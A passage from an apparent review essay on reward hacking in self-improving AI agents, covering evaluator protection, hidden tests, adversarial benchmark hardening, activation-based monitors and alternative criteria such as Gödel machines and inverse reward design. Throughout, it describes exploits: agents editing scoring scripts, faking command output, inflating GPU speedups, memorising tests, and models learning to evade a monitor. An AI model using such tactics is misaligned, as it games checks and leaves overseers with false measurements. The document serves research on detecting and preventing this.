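Here, using the agent's own tests gave about 80% of SEAL's improvement, as long as the system could restore the old version. In the larger comparison, which did not equalise the number of proposals, using them gave no improvement. The average across the five models that finished was 9.6 with the agent's own tests, 9.8 with no protection and 21.6 with SEAL. An outside judge therefore seems to help, but how much is uncertain. SSA's ability to undo changes could be valuable even if the score is a mediocre measure of performance, as long as the score sometimes falls when performance does.

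Scores in SEAL's hidden games can also be misleading. In one run, SEAL accepted a change that raised the score in those games from 12.7 to 14.2, while the score in the separate final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

### Selecting on private grades at a fixed cost

AIDE² comes closest of these systems to maximising reward per unit time. The company Weco AI built it to improve AI research agents, which try to make a given piece of code score better on some measure. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave each research agent a fixed dollar budget per task, which covered both using the language model and running the code it wrote.

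The agent sees a public score while it works and hands in one solution when the money runs out. AIDE² then scores that solution on private data. If *rₜ*(*a*) is the private score of agent *a* on task *t*, and there are *T* tasks, the agent's grade is

*g*(*a*) = (*r*₁(*a*) + *r*₂(*a*) + … + *r*_*T*(*a*))/*T*.

A second agent reads the code of earlier versions and their grades, then proposes a rewrite. AIDE² builds on the rewrite only if it gets the highest grade so far.

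Every version gets the same budget, so ranking versions by grade is the same as ranking them by grade per dollar. An agent that wastes money on long deliberation has less left for trying solutions. Unlike SSA, AIDE² tests every version on the same tasks, so a version gets no advantage from being introduced during a favorable period. AIDE² also leaves the cost of searching for better versions out of the grade, whereas Schmidhuber included all learning time in the reward rate.

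Over eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Srikanth and colleagues then tested several agents on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection, and measured reward hacking on GPU programs. Higher numbers are better in every column except the last.

| Agent | Contest problems (ALE-Bench) | Machine learning (MLE-Bench) | Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | Research code (FML-Bench) | Reward hacking |
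|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% | 55% |
| After rewrite 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% | 39% |
| After rewrite 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% | 32% |
| Engineers' agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% | 39% |

The gains on weather forecasting are strong evidence of real improvement, because the selection tasks contained nothing similar. Part of the improvement came from the agent using its budget better. The starting agent put its entire history into most of its requests to the language model, so they grew longer and more expensive. The final agent used a short summary instead. By the end of a run, its requests were about a seventh the size of the starting agent's on the machine-learning tasks and about a fiftieth on the contest problems.

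The fall in reward hacking is less certain. The percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 of 38 test cases, each of which places one GPU program in one kind of neural network. The drop from 21 to 12 is suggestive, but the difference between the engineers' agent, with 15, and the final agent, with 12, could easily be chance. The ICLR study also defined hacking differently. Here, a program counts as a hack if it runs more than 1.02 times as fast by itself but crashes in training or keeps less than half of its speedup there. An agent that never made a program faster would have a hacking rate of zero, so a lower rate alone doesn't show that an agent has become more honest.

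Srikanth and colleagues did not determine which rewrites lowered the rate. One candidate is the final agent's instruction reminding the language model that private data will decide its score and that it should prefer robust solutions. Another rewrite was supposed to stop the agent from choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the choices from the outside benchmarks, the new rule had never changed which solution the agent picked. AIDE² kept this useless rule along with useful ones, as SSA sometimes does.

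On one task in the run, the private scoring script failed on every test case if any single case failed. The final agent's code includes a small patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues emphasise that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it.

The repair itself is reassuring, but the way it was selected is less reassuring about the protection around the score. A rewrite of the agent changed how a private evaluation behaved, and AIDE² selected it for its grade. A patch that hid failures would also have raised the grade, so the selection rule could not distinguish it from a repair. Someone would have had to read the code to find out which had happened.

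It is still unclear whether the system became better at improving itself. In the main run, the engineers' agent proposed the rewrites and stayed the same throughout. Srikanth and colleagues later gave this job to the agent from rewrite 47 and compared the two agents over three runs each. Final grades averaged 0.780 with the agent from rewrite 47 and 0.782 with the engineers' agent, so neither was clearly better.

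### Why the results differ

The results varied partly because the programs had different amounts of control over their evaluators. H59 could write to the records that determined its worth, and the Atari agents could rewrite their tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its detector, but it controlled the log that the detector read. In the ICLR study, the agents controlled none of the tests, but their public scores often rose without real gains. Protecting the evaluator can therefore prevent tampering, but it does not make a poor proxy accurate.

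What the agent can see also matters. Zhang and colleagues observed more hacking when the agent could see the code that checked for invented results, though they give no figures. Guo and colleagues ran a version of SEAL that showed the agent numerical scores. Five of six models averaged lower on Breakout than with SEAL's yes-or-no feedback, and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7. Each model had only three runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

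AIDE² offers a more direct comparison, because every version had both a public and a private score. About a quarter of the rewrites that it graded and rejected had beaten the current best version on the public score. A system that selected on the public score could have adopted them. The private scores were only partly secret, because the agent proposing rewrites saw those of earlier versions. Over a much longer run, that agent might learn to raise the private scores without improving the research agents.

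The effect of longer optimisation depends on which score the system optimises. In the ICLR study, agents optimising a public score drifted further from real performance between 10 and 100 steps. AIDE²'s measured hacking rate fell over 85 rewrites, but it selected those rewrites on private grades. Longer searches give a system more chances to find a flaw, though a flaw that is easy to reach may turn up almost at once. Agent 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine found a hack in two modifications.

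These comparisons are rough because the studies used different language models, tasks and definitions of hacking. Repeated runs would help, but few researchers do them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies of systems that their authors describe as recursively self-improving. Of these studies, 60% tested the result on tasks not used for selection, and only 22% repeated the whole process at least twice and evaluated the results independently. Of 26 studies that claimed to have improved the improvement process itself, four compared an earlier and a later version of that process from the same starting point with the same budget.

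Two further complete runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking only in agents from the first run, so it is not known whether selection on private grades would reduce hacking again.

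## Which safeguards keep the measurement honest?

The delivery robot's owner can keep parcels per hour as the only criterion and try to protect the count. The owner can lock the counter, make spot checks that the robot can't predict, look for loopholes before the robot finds them, or demand more evidence before a change to the robot becomes permanent. Researchers have tried versions of all these measures on AI agents, and most work against one kind of failure but do little about the others.

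### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

SSA's learners could change their probabilities but not the stack or the procedure that compared reward rates, and Lenat had to add a similar protected core to Eurisko. Such a boundary is harder to draw for a coding agent that trains machine-learning models, because its working folder often holds the training code, the test data and the scoring script, and the agent may have permission to edit all of them.

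In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested which parts of such a folder need protection. Their agents had to improve programs that classify loans, images or film reviews. An agent could cheat by editing the script that reports the score or by reading the test data during training. One defence computed the score with a clean copy of the script stored elsewhere, so edits had no effect. The other blocked access to the test data during training. A scripted attacker tried both kinds of cheating in 120 runs per arrangement with each of two language models.

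| Defence | Editing the script | Reading the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always worked | Always worked |
| Clean copy of the script | Never worked | Always worked |
| No access to test data | Always worked | Never worked |
| Both | Never worked | Never worked |

These results follow almost directly from the design, but they confirm that closing one route does nothing to close the other.

Agents that were not told to cheat never read the test data, but they tampered with the evaluation script in half of their runs. That figure probably overstates deliberate cheating, because any change to the script counted as an attempt at tampering, and both language models were small enough to break a script by accident. Atinafu and Cohen used two agent designs equally often, and the rate was one half with each language model, so one design may have edited the script in nearly every run and the other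 in almost none.

The clean copy stopped all of these false scores and made the median run 25 to 31% longer. If that time counts in the reward rate, as it would under SSA, the same work yields 20 to 24% less reward per hour. The slowdown affects every policy, so it distorts comparisons only if some changes need more evaluation than others.

Locking the scoring script is not enough if the agent supplies the script's input, as agent 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the program-evolving system AlphaEvolve, recommends confirming that the rest of the program is unchanged and running the evolved function twice on the same input, as well as hiding the scoring code from the language model. It also advises users to be suspicious of any answer that arrives within microseconds, a check that might have flagged some of the GPU programs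 that hid their work from a timer.

### Tests that the system cannot see

A locked evaluator can still run poor tests. *SpecBench* measures this problem on 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests combine the same features and require nothing beyond the written specification. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query.

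All the agents passed nearly every visible test, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden pass rates rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. On the largest tasks, the worst gap was 100 points. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a working compiler. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap.

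*SpecBench* counts the whole gap as reward hacking. This is too broad, because an agent that honestly fails to make its features work together gets the same result as one that memorises the tests. The difference hardly matters for a rule that keeps whatever scores highest, since the visible score is misleading in both cases.

Hidden tests were less informative in *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which withheld up to ten tests from each of 154 contest problems and let agents read and edit the rest. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacking and three were shortcuts that work only for some inputs, but the other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed a rare case. Three shortcuts by Claude Code also passed every test, including the hidden ones.

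How the researchers chose the hidden tests may explain some of the difference. *EVILGENIE* drew them at random from the same set as the visible tests, so a shortcut that worked on the visible tests could also work on the hidden ones. *SpecBench* used hidden tests of a different kind from the visible ones. Similarly, a robot's owner who rechecks random deliveries on the usual streets will catch invented deliveries, but won't learn whether the robot can handle a block of flats.

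GPT-5, a language model, read the problem and the final code and detected hacks better than the hidden tests did. On problems with sound tests, it missed none of the known hacks and raised one false alarm. However, the data contained only 12 hacks, and people didn't review most of the solutions that no method had flagged. On nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two hacks. It couldn't see the tests, so code written to match a wrong answer looked like an honest mistake. Gabor and colleagues note that such judges have done worse on larger programs. Hidden tests are cheaper, and an agent can't change their results with a persuasive comment in its code.

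Hidden tests lose some of their value each time their results guide the next change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) names this reuse and chance as reasons why systems that accept every higher score can lose their early gains. AIDE² used private grades for selection but showed them to the agent that proposed rewrites. A score given to three decimal places can carry about ten bits of information per round, whereas a yes or no carries at most one. *TAME* (2026), a paper on rules for accepting changes, describes a system called REUSE that uses the same test set in every round and tells the proposing agent only whether its change was accepted. The agent can still learn about the tests from these answers, but more slowly.

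### Finding loopholes before the agent does

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, asked three leading language models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the evaluators' code. The models found a way to cheat on 323 tasks, or 16%. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes, and the evaluator ran a standard program to list them. One model replaced that program with a script that printed the three sizes.

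The researchers then automated the repairs. One language model attacks the evaluator, with access to its code. A second changes the evaluator to block the attack. A third tries to solve the task honestly, and the change stays only if that solution still passes. The cycle repeats until the attacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. Tasks with similar evaluators share repairs.

On KernelBench, where the score is the old running time divided by the new one, an attacker slowed the original program by making it do useless calculations before each timing, and so obtained a speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attackers without access to the evaluator's code found this exploit. A learner under SSA would gain in the same way if it could lower the reward recorded in an old checkpoint, which is one reason to protect the stack as well as the counter.

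Gemini 3 Flash attacked and repaired the evaluator. Zhong and colleagues then tested the repaired evaluator against two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. All the KernelBench tasks in the study share one evaluator, so the team scored it on a single task.

| KernelBench evaluator | Successful attacks, Gemini | Successful attacks, Opus | Honest solutions accepted, Gemini | Honest solutions accepted, Opus |
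|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 61% | 98% | 90% |
| After the repairs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After loosening two repairs | 0% | 0% | 98% | 92% |

The middle row shows a case where repairs made the evaluator reject every solver. To save computing time, the researchers had replaced the honest solver on KernelBench with one stored solution. That solution didn't load custom GPU code in the standard way, so the repairs could block the standard method without anyone noticing. The researchers then had a model relax the two repairs responsible.

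The zeros show that the repairs block a wide range of existing attacks, including ones by stronger models, but a new attacker might still get through. Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once and ran the same programs against every version of the evaluator, so the attackers could not adapt to the repairs. The weaker model inside the loop was still finding new exploits when the run ended.

The gains were smaller on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, where the evaluators have less in common. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at cheating fell from 39% to 17% without hints, but only from 50% to 39% when it was told about published exploits. The share of honest attempts that passed also dropped, from 76% to 65%. In one task, a repair compared part of a calculation with a reference version, which stopped cheats but also rejected valid solutions that did the calculation differently.

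### Evaluators that change with the agent

Some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test. For these, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI evaluators evolve alongside the agents they score. In each period of the search, one fixed evaluator scores all the agents, while rival evaluators compete on a separate set of examples with known answers, such as papers that a venue accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, the best rival replaces the current evaluator if it scores higher on those examples. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator.

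The fixed examples limit how far a replacement can go wrong. Let *Q* be an evaluator's true accuracy on them, and suppose every estimate of *Q* is within *η* of the truth. Then

*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2*η*.

With estimates accurate to 1.5 points, a replacement can be at most 3 points less accurate than the evaluator it replaces.

Deleting old scores would also help SSA. False points stay in its totals, so it can keep an exploit long after the owner has corrected the counter. The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps the agents' old outputs and can rescore them with the new evaluator. Similarly, if the robot kept a delivery log that the corrected counter could recount, the false points would disappear from the totals and SSA would remove the exploit at its next evaluation.

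The system corrected one known bias, which favored AI-written papers. A reviewer from a comparison search with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 29 to 31% of AI-written papers and 32% of human ones. But half of the human papers had actually been accepted, so it brought the rates together partly by rejecting too many human papers. Equal rates are also the right target only if the AI-written papers are as good as the human ones, and no human reviewer read the AI-written papers.

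The evidence for better agents depends on who judges them. With about the same amount of search, a panel of AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers from the system's paper-writing agent, compared with 21.8% from an agent produced by the comparison search. In mathematics, the system's best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7 for its proofs, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. But one of the three graders came from the same search as the agent. Without that grader, the agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system averaged 4.08. The agent also earned full marks less often, on 48% of proofs compared with 55%.

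The coding result is more convincing because it was scored by ordinary hidden tests. The new system solved 82.1% of tasks, and the comparison search solved 75.0%. The evolving evaluator only helped guide the search, by adding a review of each program to the test results.

### How much evidence a rewrite needs

Even a sound evaluator gives noisy scores, and a system that tries enough rewrites will eventually accept a useless one by luck. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the probability that this ever happens. Their system may use any data to find a promising rewrite. It then freezes the rewrite and compares it with the current version on fresh test cases. Each comparison uses up part of an error budget *δ*, and one possible share for the *k*-th comparison is

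*α*ₖ = *δ*/(*k*(*k* + 1)).

Since 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), neighbouring terms cancel and the shares add up to *δ*. With a budget of 5%, the first rewrite has a 2.5% chance of passing if it is useless, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The chance of accepting any useless or harmful rewrite is therefore at most 5%, however long the system runs.

The strictness has a price in test cases. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and a rewrite really improves the average by *μ*. In a simple version of the test, the rewrite passes with probability at least 1 − *β* if the number of paired comparisons exceeds

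(2/*μ*²) × (√ln(1/*α*ₖ) + √ln(1/*β*))².

For *β* = 10%, this gives:

| Rewrite | Comparisons for a gain of 10 points | Comparisons for a gain of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2,400 | 59,000 |
| 10th | 3,700 | 92,000 |
| 100th | 5,000 | 126,000 |

More efficient tests need fewer comparisons, but confirming a small improvement still takes many. The shrinking budget adds far fewer comparisons than the small size of the gain does.

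Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that chooses settings for numerical calculations. A system that accepted whatever looked better in eight comparisons made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the error budget, the system made no false acceptances and its final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. A plain 5% test for each rewrite, with no overall budget, did just as well with fewer comparisons. In four simulated settings, the budget led to fewer false acceptances than the plain test but also to lower final scores, because it blocked more useful rewrites. Almost all the false acceptances it prevented were of rewrites that had no effect.

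*PACE* (2026) found a similar pattern in language-model agents. A rule that accepted every higher score made 13 to 21 changes per run, and a later check found that 72 to 100% of them were not improvements. Statistical rules accepted fewer than one change per run. On the weakest agent, the simple rule lowered accuracy by about 5 points, while the statistical rule kept it at its starting level. The lack of improvement fits Hu and Tang's finding that stricter rules didn't raise final scores.

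A statistical threshold protects only against chance, so it can't detect a counter that has been tampered with. Wu and colleagues assume that the system can't change the evaluator, the fresh data or the record of the budget, and they say their method can't fix a badly chosen objective. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) leaves open whether such guarantees hold when an agent writes its own proposals and each accepted change alters the conditions under which the agent is judged. This difficulty is extreme for SSA, because a learner with a single life can't run the old and new policies on the same fresh cases.

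### Watching the agent's internal states

A monitor looks for signs of hacking instead of relying on the score. In the ICLR study of code-improving agents, asking a model to review its own search gave mixed results. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) describes a monitor that instead reads the model's internal activity and was built before the model started to hack.

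The researchers began with GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model that hardly ever hacked its coding tasks. Another model wrote examples of three kinds of reasoning: using an exploit, considering one but solving the task honestly, and never considering one. The researchers ran these texts through GPT-OSS-20B and trained a small network, the monitor, to recognise the exploit passages from the model's internal activity. They then froze the monitor and applied it to a later version of the model, which had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit the evaluator despite instructions not to.

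The old monitor still worked. It scored a word fragment from a hacking passage higher than one from honest text 99.5% of the time. Across 553 responses, it flagged every hacked one and raised 14 false alarms, ten of which contained passages about hacking. The researchers also used it to change the model's internal activity whenever the hacking score rose. On 64 problems, this cut detected hacking from 37.5% to zero and raised the number of honest solutions that passed the tests from 12 to 14, although the model more often gave no answer.

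Using a monitor in training is riskier because training then changes the behaviour the monitor has to detect, as *hacktrace* (2026) points out. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared two ways of doing it. When they reduced the reward for flagged text, hacking stayed near zero for 720 training steps in all three runs, and the monitor could still detect nearly all known hacks. When they trained the model directly to lower the monitor's score, the monitor no longer flagged known hacks by the end.

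Goodhart's law may explain this. The direct method changes the model's internal activity in whatever way lowers the score, and hiding the signs of hacking may be easier than removing the hacking. A reduced reward affects the model only through the text it writes, which puts less pressure on the monitor's input. It is unknown whether the monitor would still work after much longer training. The experiment covered only one model and three kinds of exploit that the researchers had described to the monitor in advance.

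### Safety checks that go out of date

A program that passed every test may become unsafe when the rules change. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that must check for permission before they act. Language models rewrote the programs to make them more efficient. One natural way to do this is to store the result of a permission check and repeat the check only when the user's own record changes. The study then added a rule that let somebody else withdraw permission without changing that record. The original program remained correct because it checked every time, but some of the optimised ones kept acting without permission.

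The system selected programs from an archive, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. In 22 of 48 runs, it kept using an unsafe program through 100 rewrites because it relied on old scores, although the archive also contained a correct program. Retesting the archive under the new rule led to a correct choice in all 48 runs, but a few of the chosen programs still proved unsafe in tests with unfamiliar sequences of events.

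Rejecting bad rewrites doesn't help if the program already running is bad. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. A rule that keeps the current program unless a replacement is better left an unsafe program running in all 14. Reverting to the original program restored safety in each case. Repairs also worked better when they started from the original. Of 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of rewriting the failed version, compared with one when the six rounds started from the original.

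SSA keeps testing its surviving changes, but it restores an earlier policy without checking whether that policy suits present conditions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a safer way to undo changes, which restores an earlier program only if it passes the current tests and pauses the system if none does. In a separate comparison, after 12 rounds of rewriting under this rule, the final programs were correct and used on average over 43% fewer resources to run than the originals, not counting those used for testing.

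The researchers knew when the permission rule changed and immediately supplied new tests for it. Without those tests, the unsafe programs would have kept their perfect scores.

### Losses that the evaluator does not measure

One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. Zhong and colleagues found that no change to the evaluator's code could prevent cheating on this task. The test environment has no access to the underlying disk, so a properly destroyed file looks exactly like one the agent has only deleted, and every check passes in both cases.

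The same thing could happen to the delivery robot. Suppose it learns to save time by driving along the pavement, forcing people in wheelchairs into the road. It delivers every parcel to the right door, and the locked counter records each one correctly. Surprise inspections find the parcels in place, and a month of extra data confirms that the robot is faster. The parcel count doesn't measure the harm, so the owner will learn of it only if somebody looks at the street or listens to the people who use it.

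## What could replace reward per unit time as the criterion?

Locks, hidden tests and monitors protect the measurement but don't change the criterion, so the delivery robot still keeps whatever raises its reward rate. A designer could change the criterion instead. Any replacement has to deal with both tampering and mismeasurement, which means accurately counting the wrong thing, as with the robot that forces wheelchair users into the road.

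### Proof instead of measurement

SSA makes a change first and measures its effect afterwards. The Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, runs a rewrite only after it has proved that the rewrite raises expected utility. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives a typical utility function:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = the expected value of *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*), given *s* and *Env*.

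Here *s* is the full state of the machine, including its software, *Env* is the state of its surroundings, *r*(*t*) is the reward input at the present step *t*, and *T* is the last step of the machine's life. Schmidhuber adds that a designer could choose another function, such as reward per time interval, so a Gödel machine could pursue the same quantity that SSA compares.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the starting software, the cost of each computation, the rewards and whatever the designer assumes about the surroundings. The search program can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of logic or recording something it has read from its own memory. It looks for a proof that, at some time *t*₁,

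*u*(switch to the new program at *t*₁) > *u*(keep the old program at *t*₁).

If it finds one in time, the new program takes over and may replace any of the software, including the proof search.

The right-hand side includes both the value of the old behaviour and the value of continuing the search, since the old program might find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows from this. If the axioms are consistent, a switch that passes the test is worth more than waiting for any alternative the search would produce.

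Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine "theoretically much more powerful" than SSA, which measures past changes and does not necessarily encourage provably optimal ones. One change left the robot earning nothing for 20 hours and then 1 point an hour instead of 0.5. SSA undoes this change if it evaluates the robot's reward at hour 30. A Gödel machine whose axioms implied those rates could calculate that, with 1,000 hours left, the change brings 980 points instead of 500, and would accept it.

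A real robot rarely has such axioms. Some rewrites are easy to justify, such as one that doubles the speed of part of the proof search and takes almost no time to make. But to prove that a new route is faster, the robot needs somebody to supply assumptions about traffic, weather and doorbells. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will also fail to find many proofs that do exist. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. He is right that people can't guarantee an improvement without a proof, but engineers improve programs all the time by testing them, and so did SSA's learners.

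Requiring a proof also doesn't prevent tampering when utility is the sum of reward inputs. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of the input are both 1, and only outside inputs can change those bits. This rules out forging an entry in the machine's own memory, but not putting a chip on the cable to send two ones every second. If the robot normally gets that signal once every two hours, the chip brings as much reward in an hour as 7,200 hours of deliveries. A proof that fitting the chip raises utility would be valid, and probably shorter than a proof about a better route, because a cable is easier to model than a city.

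Schmidhuber describes similar cases. In one, the machine earns the most reward by pressing a lever forever, and a short proof shows that it should start at once. In another, the task is to activate a "pleasure center" as fast as possible, and the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof search. He calls such environments uninteresting, but a robot with a chip on its cable has created one. A machine that has deleted its proof search may also be harder to correct than an SSA learner. If the owner disabled the chip, SSA would eventually remove the exploit, but the machine would have no procedure for changing back.

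### Judging the future by the present goal

A Gödel machine may replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) traces a more general principle, current-reward-function optimisation, to Schmidhuber's design. Under this principle, the agent predicts what the world will be like and scores that prediction with its current reward function, even if a different one will be running by then.

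Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at step *t*, *Θ*ₜ the reward function at that step, and *k* the current step. The agent maximises the sum of *R*(*s*ₜ; *Θ*ₖ) over future steps instead of the sum of *R*(*s*ₜ; *Θ*ₜ).

Everitt and colleagues analyse the difference with causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing can affect another. For the delivery robot, three paths matter:

- delivery: today's action → where the parcels are → reward
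- false count: today's action → tomorrow's counter → reward
- control: today's action → tomorrow's counter → tomorrow's action → where the parcels are → reward.

An agent can gain by influencing its counter only if the counter lies on a path from its action to its reward. Scoring the future with today's counter removes the false-count path, because tomorrow's counter no longer directly affects the reward. The control path remains, because tomorrow's robot will pursue whatever tomorrow's counter rewards. A robot that plans for this will protect its counter even from its owner, as the realistic agent does.

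A designer can remove the control path as well by having the robot plan as if today's counter would guide all its later actions. When it later acts, the robot follows whichever counter it has then.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area. Its initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. The agent gets the correct function if it passes the user, and it can also step on tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

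| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises future reward, whatever function supplies it | Makes both rocks and diamonds worth +1 and collects both |
| Uses its present function and plans for the effects of a change | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores those effects | Doesn't avoid the user, gets the correction and collects diamonds |

The last agent does what the designer wanted because it is indifferent to changes in its function. For the same reason, it won't protect the function from accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether protection from accidents or ease of correction matters more.

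The result also depends on which arrows are missing from the diagram. For example, if other people can read the robot's reward function, the robot may have an incentive to change that function to convince them that it will cooperate.

In a self-improving system, scoring each rewrite with the old counter would expose a rewrite that counts every parcel as ten, but not a robot that tapes a photograph of a full doorstep over its camera, because the old counter would count the parcels in the photograph too. It does nothing for the wheelchair users either, because the old counter also left them out. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to specify a good reward function.

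### Valuing the world instead of the signal

Hibbard's model-based utility addresses the problem of the photograph. The agent first infers a model of the world from its past actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the world according to that model. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. When they are out of sight, he still believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about the dogs in his model of the world rather than about what he sees. Watching a film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

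Let *h* be the history of actions and observations, and let *m* be the model that best combines a good fit to *h* with a high prior probability, which favours short programs. A model leaves some facts uncertain, so utility is an average over the possible hidden histories *z*:

*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *m*) × *u*ₘ(*h*, *z*).

Suppose a parcel is worth 1 if it is with the right person and 0 otherwise. A robot that has watched the recipient take the parcel may be 95% sure it was delivered, which gives a utility of 0.95. If the robot leaves the parcel in the van and turns on a chip that reports a delivery, the report doesn't raise the utility, because the robot's history includes turning on the chip and the robot uses its model to attribute the report to the chip. The chip also makes it harder to see where later parcels go, so using it tends to lower utility.

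The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model the function refers to. Hibbard distinguishes cases by how much the designer knows about the environment. In chess, the designer can build in the model and define utility directly. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. The designer knows some things about the physical world, so they supply specifications, such as a person's name, address and photographs, and the agent looks for something in its model that matches. If nothing matches, it must keep searching or fail.

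A wrong match may be worse than none. If "delivered" matches "parcel touches doorstep", the robot can touch each doorstep with the parcel and drive on. Everitt and colleagues point out that retraining can also change how a model stores its beliefs. The same 90% confidence that a parcel has arrived may be stored as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and as (0.1, 0.9) afterwards. A utility function based on those numbers would then reward the opposite behaviour, even though the deliveries themselves had not changed.

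Hibbard shows that the approach avoids self-delusion in two simple examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. His argument that an agent will not corrupt its own goal also assumes a planner that predicts the effect of each change, which SSA does not do. If SSA's reward came from the robot's beliefs, a random rewrite that made the robot believe every parcel had arrived would raise the reward rate, and SSA would keep the rewrite.

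### Treating the reward as evidence about the goal

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the designer's reward function only as evidence of what the designer wants, whereas all the methods so far take it literally. The paper assumes that designers choose a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. The reward is therefore good evidence of what they want in those situations but poor evidence of what they want in others.

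In their main example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot later works on maps that are 5% lava, which she never considered. Each candidate for her true goal is a list of weights *w*, one for each type of terrain. The robot's belief in a candidate, after seeing Alice's reward, is

*P*(*w* | Alice's reward) ∝ *P*(*w*) × exp(*β* × *w*·*φ*)/*Z*(*w*).

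*P*(*w*) is the belief the robot started with. The list *φ* holds the average amount of each terrain that a robot following Alice's reward meets on the training map, and *w*·*φ* is the value of that behaviour if *w* is her true goal. *β* expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. *Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written, so that a candidate doesn't become more probable just because it assigns every behaviour a high value.

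The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in *φ* is zero whatever reward Alice writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and *Z*(*w*), and Alice's reward gives the robot no information about lava.

Its planning has to use that uncertainty. Suppose a short cut across two lava cells gains 0.6 points by reducing driving, and the robot considers lava weights of −5, 0 and 5 per cell equally likely. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route that does best under the worst plausible weights. At −5 per cell, the short cut is worth 0.6 − 10 = −9.4 points, so the robot drives around the lava.

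The same reasoning reduces some reward hacking. In a second version, two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training, but lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. A robot that took its reward literally could drive to the lava. Inverse reward design led the robot to the target that both sensors identified.

In harder tests, the robot using inverse reward design had no lava sensor, only 50 raw numbers per cell, but it still avoided lava more often than a literal robot did. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The robot using inverse reward design had difficulty because it had to explain behaviour based on those labels with a weighted sum of the raw numbers, and also work out how uncertain the weights were.

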